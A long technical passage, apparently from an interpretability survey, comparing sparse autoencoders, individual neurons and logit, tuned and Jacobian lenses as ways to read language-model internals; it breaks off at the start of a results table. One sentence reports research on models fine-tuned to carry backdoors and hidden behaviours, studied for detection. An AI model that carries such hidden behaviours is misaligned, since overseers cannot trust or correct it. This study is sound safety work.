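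The RAVEL benchmark tests causal editing. Researchers replace some feature values in the activation for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo", then check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5, so the near tie on Llama, 0.49 against 0.53, may mean only that neither dictionary edits this model much. On Gemma, where the trained SAE does edit well, the frozen decoder is clearly worse.

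The closest ties on Gemma come from the soft-frozen decoder, which could have learned a good deal despite its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any particular concept. But a vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, and 0.6 is very high in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 leaves much less room to learn, yet the scores on Gemma fell only modestly, to 0.64 for sparse probing and 0.68 for causal editing.

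Automatic labels were also a poor guide. Features of the soft-frozen SAE had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The fully trained SAE was still significantly better than the frozen versions at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, because a sparse probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of a meaningful dictionary when random directions get 0.69.

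Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and trained SAEs on the activations. The randomised models had no learned concepts to find. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions largely overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token fresh noise every time it appeared. The gap between the random and trained versions was wider in the smallest models.

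The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. A feature that is active only on the word "castle" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about castles. Most features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens, at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they had become more abstract. The standard score did not reflect this difference.

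### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a model's real concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

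In Pythia 160M, two SAEs trained with different random seeds, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more of their features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

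Some of the features without a partner were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would have missed the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in one useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

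If researchers train one SAE before a model update and another after it, many features will seem to have disappeared even if the update changed nothing. They need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ before they can attribute any difference to the update.

More training data makes the features more consistent, even after the usual scores stop improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. With only 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, and sparse probing was sometimes better. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference was only 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

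A looser standard, which only required the encoder and decoder to agree on a feature's partner, would have hidden the problem, because they agreed for 67% of the features even at 5 million activations. Some of those partners were poor matches. In an example from another SAE, a feature for cancer and other medical topics had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on smaller and larger datasets approach the same features as both datasets grow. In particular, there must be a single best dictionary, and training must find it. The disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

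### What differs between runs

A feature may be missing from another run because it was noise, or because the other SAE described the same region of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

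The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more often to spelling than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

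Yet together the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, and that region was smaller than the one the stable features occupied. The circle of weekdays from earlier shows how this can happen. Any two axes in its plane can describe it, so different SAEs can learn different axes and still capture the same plane. A researcher who compared only single features would miss that match and report a failure.

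The features that matter most seem to be the stable ones, except at the very top of the ranking. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In five of ten models, 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

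They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few token positions. Because of these values, a single direction can account for most of the variation in a layer's activations (70% to 99.9% in the models they studied). An SAE has to reconstruct that direction accurately, but it can do so in endless ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (6, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a value of 6 would represent it fully. But two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 5, also add up to (6, 0), because their second entries cancel. Setting one of them to zero leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), which is far from (6, 0). Each feature therefore looks important, although neither represents anything by itself, and training with another seed will produce a different set.

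Unlike a TopK rule, a sparsity penalty counts against the two-feature solution, because 5 + 5 is more than 6. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%.

The same large direction inflates the fraction of variance explained, the main measure of reconstruction. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

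A simple repair is to remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5% with this change. Ranking the features without those that point partly along the dominant direction works about as well and needs no retraining. Neither change makes the whole dictionary stable, and the overall share of matching features stayed between 44% and 68%.

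The two findings are compatible. The troublesome features made up only about 1% of each dictionary, so Gerasimov and colleagues would rarely have removed them when they removed random samples of features. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important features to reappear more often. The troublesome features are still a problem because researchers often start from the top of the ranking.

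### Small changes to the input

Even within a single SAE, the list of active features can be a poor description of what a text is about. If features were independent concepts, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five suitable adjectives to each. It compared the features active on the noun itself with and without an adjective, for example on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

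Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and the share rose as the researchers added adjectives. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, is one possible cause, but SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern.

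The SAE may not be at fault, because attention moves information about "yellow" to the position of "shovel" and changes the activation there. The model may also represent a yellow shovel as something other than yellow plus shovel. Either way, a monitor built on a single feature would be risky, because an irrelevant adjective might switch the feature off.

### SAEs against simpler methods

An unstable dictionary could still be useful, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it would give SAE research lower priority. In its main case study, the team tried to detect harmful intent in user requests. Ordinary linear probes on the activations generalised better to new kinds of data than probes restricted to a few SAE features. This is not very surprising, because a probe on SAE features can only use information the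 SAE preserves, and Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs lost 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

SAEs also disappointed at steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a method has to make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept in a way that ruins the text. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

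Defenders of SAEs replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. An automatic label describes the texts that activate a feature, but the feature may not make the model write similar text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed an output score that estimates a feature's effect on the model's output, so that researchers can discard features with little effect before steering.

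Delisle and Tan also have some evidence that how features are selected matters. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the 50 most important. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded the features that point partly along the dominant direction, the success rate rose, but only to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

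The strongest reply on AxBench itself is Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They replaced automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They then checked how well the activity of each feature in two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

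On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. They did worse than prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the labels were largely accurate descriptions of what the features do. The output score contributed little, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the better labels.

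This comparison favors SAEs in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA result from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not rerun LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only the 50 best-matching pairs. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for any concept a developer needs. They do not recommend the method for products, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

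The case for SAEs is therefore weak when the concept already has a name. A developer with labelled examples can train a probe, and one who wants the model to talk about baseball can prompt it to. Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled posts to find their features, so they gave up the main advantage of SAEs, which is that they work without labels.

The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is stronger when they are used for discovery. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the same group with this advice as its title: *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Instability does less harm here because researchers can test each candidate concept by collecting labelled examples, training a probe and trying steering. They can also train several SAEs with different seeds and examine all the candidates. However, they cannot conclude that a concept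 is absent because no feature for it turned up.

Researchers now disagree mainly about how often SAEs lead them to something important that they would have missed by reading the model's outputs or testing their own guesses. Sparse probing, RAVEL and AxBench cannot measure this, because each starts from a concept that already has a name.

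## Can single neurons be read directly?

Researchers can study the neurons in a language model's MLP layers without training a second network. Everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons to work with, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on it may share fewer than half their features. Even so, much of the field gave up on reading neurons around 2023. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake, and other researchers published supporting experiments in November.

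### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous example of a neuron that is hard to interpret is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models have also been hard to interpret. GPT-4's automatic explanations of neurons in GPT-2 fitted poorly. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Towards Monosemanticity* also used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model, and these were much easier to interpret.

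*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) mentions two further reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so knowing what a neuron meant in one layer might not help interpret neurons in the next. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so there was no single neuron to inspect or edit.

Superposition appeared to explain most of this, and it implied that researchers had to separate the concepts before they could study them.

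### What a gated neuron computes

The simple neuron from earlier takes one weighted sum and sets it to zero if it is negative. Most current language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input *x* and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

The neuron then adds *a* *w* to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors *g*, *u* and *w*, which stay the same for every input. SiLU(*s*) is *s*/(1 + e^−*s*). It is close to *s* when *s* is large and positive, and close to zero when *s* is large and negative, so the first sum acts as a gate.

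Suppose the first sum is 3, so SiLU gives about 2.86. If the second sum is 2, *a* is about 5.7. If it is −2, *a* is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. If the first sum is −3, SiLU gives only about −0.14, so the neuron adds very little whether the second sum is 2 or −2. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles, and the two can have different functions. Which side is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both *u* and *w* leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged.

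A neuron can fire (have a value *a* far from zero) on many different inputs, but it can only push the residual stream along one line. There are therefore two ways to read it. The older way is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for a common theme. The other is to examine how *w* affects the model's output, for example by using the Jacobian lens to find which words it makes more likely.

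Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the output, where the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its value is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of *w*.

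Describing this neuron by its output is simpler, but not necessarily more useful. The "John" neuron alone could not reliably detect conversations about password cracking, because it would also fire on Bible study.

Shone and Dunlap did their study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and they tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

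- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first finding is a count of cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. It also depends partly on the lens, which describes outputs in words and may miss a contribution that no word expresses. The second finding makes it easier to follow a computation through the model, because the same vector does not need a new interpretation at each layer. The third suggests that researchers can still read the pieces of a fact even though facts are distributed.

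### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which described a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his co-authors misread the circuit. His essay is informal, and he calls its argument a working hypothesis.

A Chinese press account, 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), describes the new readings. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes reduce its activation. The "dog neurons" detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Researchers had identified these neurons partly by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. Those images were full of whiskers and fur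 because the training data contained so many animals.

Cammarata's strongest argument about the car circuit is his finding that no later neuron combines the dog neurons' values to recover the car feature. If the network had stored that feature among the dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should do this.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the improved version 99% to 100% were. This suggests that much of the difficulty in interpreting the original came from its poor design. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and learn from different data.

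According to 高, Cammarata tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they were broader than the originals. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition might instead have produced neurons that each responded to several unrelated features. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare. Curves are common in photographs, so superposition may not be likely to appear in this layer.

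For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related things, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. These percentages depend on how weak a firing he ignores and what he counts as one thing.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses that resemble its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But a researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics, so a neuron's final set of uses is poor evidence for this explanation. A better test is to predict the order in which the uses appear and check it against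 earlier training checkpoints. Cammarata followed some neurons through training, including the least legible he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and reports that their new uses were related to their existing ones.

Others have found that neurons correspond less neatly to single concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept in language models also respond to other concepts, though different concepts tend to produce different strengths of firing, with little overlap. This is consistent with a neuron having one main job when it fires strongly, but not with it having only one job. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, the most important principal components (directions along which activations vary most) explained the network better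 than the most important neurons did, and that people found the components easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the same kind of design problems as InceptionV1, but that would need to be tested.

Superposition may occur in the residual stream even if it doesn't occur in MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this combination in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream than in the neurons. She also notes that VPD, a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

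The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B support her point about compression. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 entries, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. A single neuron can therefore be readable even when the sum of all the neurons' contributions is hard to separate. This means that evidence against superposition in neurons is not evidence against it in the activations that probes and most SAEs take as input.

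### Are neurons sparse and predictable?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, provides the main technical support for the essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested whether the model needs most of its neurons at any one moment. On each forward pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of these neurons' contribution therefore comes from the small share that fire strongly, although which neurons those are changes from token to token, and the others are not useless.

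inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether this holds more widely. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

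| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5% in the larger one, but the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. Understanding one token would require reading 286,000 neurons, which is more than anyone can read, however clear each one is.

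The figure for Qwen3.6 is also low partly because Tigges and colleagues left untouched, and didn't count, a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, each neuron in that expert receives only a narrow range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's grouping. They had not run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

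Tigges and colleagues then studied individual neurons by tracing which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons used its output. They grouped each neuron's firings by function and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

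Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

1. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to predict the neuron's value on each token where it fired strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
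3. A model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results, because even SAEs with partly random directions did well on a similar test. The second test is better because a description scores well only if it predicts something the model uses. But that test covers only strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues found that weaker firings are harder to describe.

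### From single neurons to a computation

Even a description of every neuron would not explain how the model reaches an answer, because neurons work together and attention heads move information between positions. Researchers also need to find the neurons that matter for a given behaviour and show that those neurons are enough to produce it.

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for subject-verb agreement. For example, the model had to prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones unchanged, and replaced every other neuron's value with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference on new sentences, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits made of SAE features.

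They also explain that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which are as arbitrary as the entries of the residual stream. Using the neurons' own values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

Researchers had chosen the grammar task in advance, so success on it does not show how much of a model's ordinary behaviour works this way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They then tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

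One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the model's predictions changed. When they removed the six neurons, the median divergence was 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they kept those six and four others that are active on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

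Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. They seem to be redundant, with each contributing to the same outcome. A researcher who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

The method found thousands of groups of neurons, including ones for closing parentheses, copying a filename from earlier in the text, and multiplication. Yet such groups explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on only 10.3% of the new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues limited groups to 128 neurons and say their search may have missed some, so the true share could be higher, but these results still fall far short of reading a model's computation from its neurons.

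### Unusual prompts and closed models

Most of Shilov and colleagues' prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. Neurons may look simple on such material but behave differently on the inputs that matter most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to the work from Goodfire, Cammarata and Tigges's employer. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

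The same post says that some transfer is likely, but that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to those labs' unpublished architectures. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is probably not an obstacle. A lab could still use an architecture or training method that makes neurons harder to read, and only someone with access to the weights can check.

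### Choosing between neurons and learned dictionaries

Neurons that are not perfectly clean can still be useful in practice if they work better than the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them as ready-made tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. For a developer with labels, a trained probe is therefore still the better choice, while neurons are an easy starting point for a developer without them.

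*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) takes a middle approach and builds each feature from a few neurons that fire together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered models better than SAE features or the difference between class averages. If such groups keep performing better, single neurons are too small a unit for many concepts, though still a good starting point for finding larger units.

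A fair comparison would use the same model, and the same agent to describe neurons, neuron groups, SAE features and random directions. The agent would have to distinguish texts that activate a unit from similar texts that don't, then predict what happens when researchers change that unit on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison should also measure how much of the model's behaviour each method explains with a given number of units. Arora and colleagues ran a small version of this last test on one grammatical task.

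Neurons would have another advantage if they kept their meanings when the model changed. Fine-tuning starts from the existing neurons, so researchers can directly compare neuron 2,760 in layer 28, for example, before and after. Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons for models fine-tuned to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

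A model trained again from random weights need not put "John" in the same place, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers have to match neurons across models by what they do. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues found families of similar neurons across independently trained GPT-2 models, as Shilov and colleagues note. Some types of neuron therefore outlast retraining, but this does not establish that most do, or that a description written for one model will fit its successor.

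## Can activations be translated into words?

Researchers can translate a language model's activations into words with its unembedding, the matrix that converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token. They can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer. Newer methods correct for differences between layers, or train a second model to describe an activation in full sentences. The output of these methods is readable, but researchers need separate tests to check whether it describes the activation accurately.

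### The logit lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, dates from 2020. Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For an activation *h* at any layer, the readout is

softmax(*U* norm(*h*))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, *U* is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing to the residual stream.

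That assumption is reasonable for a model's last layers but poor for its early ones. A tutorial called *J-Space* (2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. Lower layers gave vague continuations such as "been" and "not".

The earlier layers may well represent spiders, but along a different direction from the one the unembedding uses. Suppose the unembedding uses (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "Tuesday", while an early layer represents spiders along (0, 1) and later layers move that representation to (1, 0). The logit lens would then translate an early activation of (0, 2) as "Tuesday", even though it represents a spider.

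*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer to correct for directions that change between layers, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

This makes early layers readable, but it also trains the map to predict the answer early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests the tuned lens on a prompt where Claude had to think of Mars before it could answer "red". From 38% of the way through the model, the top word was "red", and Mars appeared only lower in the ranking, if at all. This makes the tuned lens unsuitable for finding out how the model reached its answer.

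### From one layer to the last

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built the Jacobian lens (J-lens) by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the end of the model. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. The number in row *i* and column *j* is how much entry *i* of the final activation changes for each unit of change in entry *j* of the earlier one. To compute the lens for a layer, they:

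1. Run the model on a text and take the activation at one token position.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final-layer activation with respect to it, at the same position and at every later one.
3. Average the Jacobians over all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

In symbols, the matrix for layer *ℓ* is

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t over texts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

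The readout then uses the model's own output step:

softmax(*U* norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

The logit lens is the special case in which *J*_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. In the toy example, later layers change the representation of spiders from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If they also change (1, 0) to (0, 1), *J*_ℓ swaps the two entries. The activation (0, 2) then becomes (2, 0), and the readout is now "spider". Step 2 includes later positions because a model may represent a concept several words before mentioning it.

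Averaging across texts separates what an activation generally makes the model say from what it does in one context. In a question about the number of legs on a web-spinning animal, strengthening the representation of spiders makes "8" more likely. In a story about a bite, it might make "venom" more likely. Suppose strengthening the representation raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 1,000 texts, and also raises the score of one other word by 5, a different word each time. The other word's score rises more in any single text, but the average increase across all the texts is 1 for "spider" and only 0.005 for each of the other words.

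Even when built from ten texts instead of a thousand, the J-lens beat both older lenses at finding the unspoken steps in a set of test prompts. With all thousand, it beat them on all six kinds of prompt, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is expected because it isn't designed to do that. When *J-Space* repeated the Gemma example with a J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

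### The J-space

For each layer, the lens gives one direction per vocabulary token, called a J-lens vector, which is a row of *U* *J*_ℓ. Researchers can use the vector as a probe for its token, add it to the activations to steer the model, or remove it from them.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation. To identify only part of an activation as "in words", Gurnee and colleagues had to restrict these sums. They define the J-space as all the points reachable by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point. This works much like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are already labeled with words.

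The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the middle layers, adding a J-lens vector typically improved the reconstruction more than adding a random one, up to about 25 vectors. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of what a model represents is therefore outside the J-space.

### Swapping one word for another

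Gurnee and colleagues built J-lens vectors from effects on a model's output, so the vectors should influence what the model says. It was less obvious that they would also represent reasoning steps the model never puts into words. To test this, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each of two J-lens vectors, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to "6", although neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. On 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the expected new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

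Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single swap can also change the answers to different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Swaps were less reliable across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original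 concept had been only weakly present along its J-lens vector.

The researchers tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. They built vectors for concepts by averaging activations, without using the lens, then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the five most likely outputs. In the other experiment, the model answered a two-step question, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely output.

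| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
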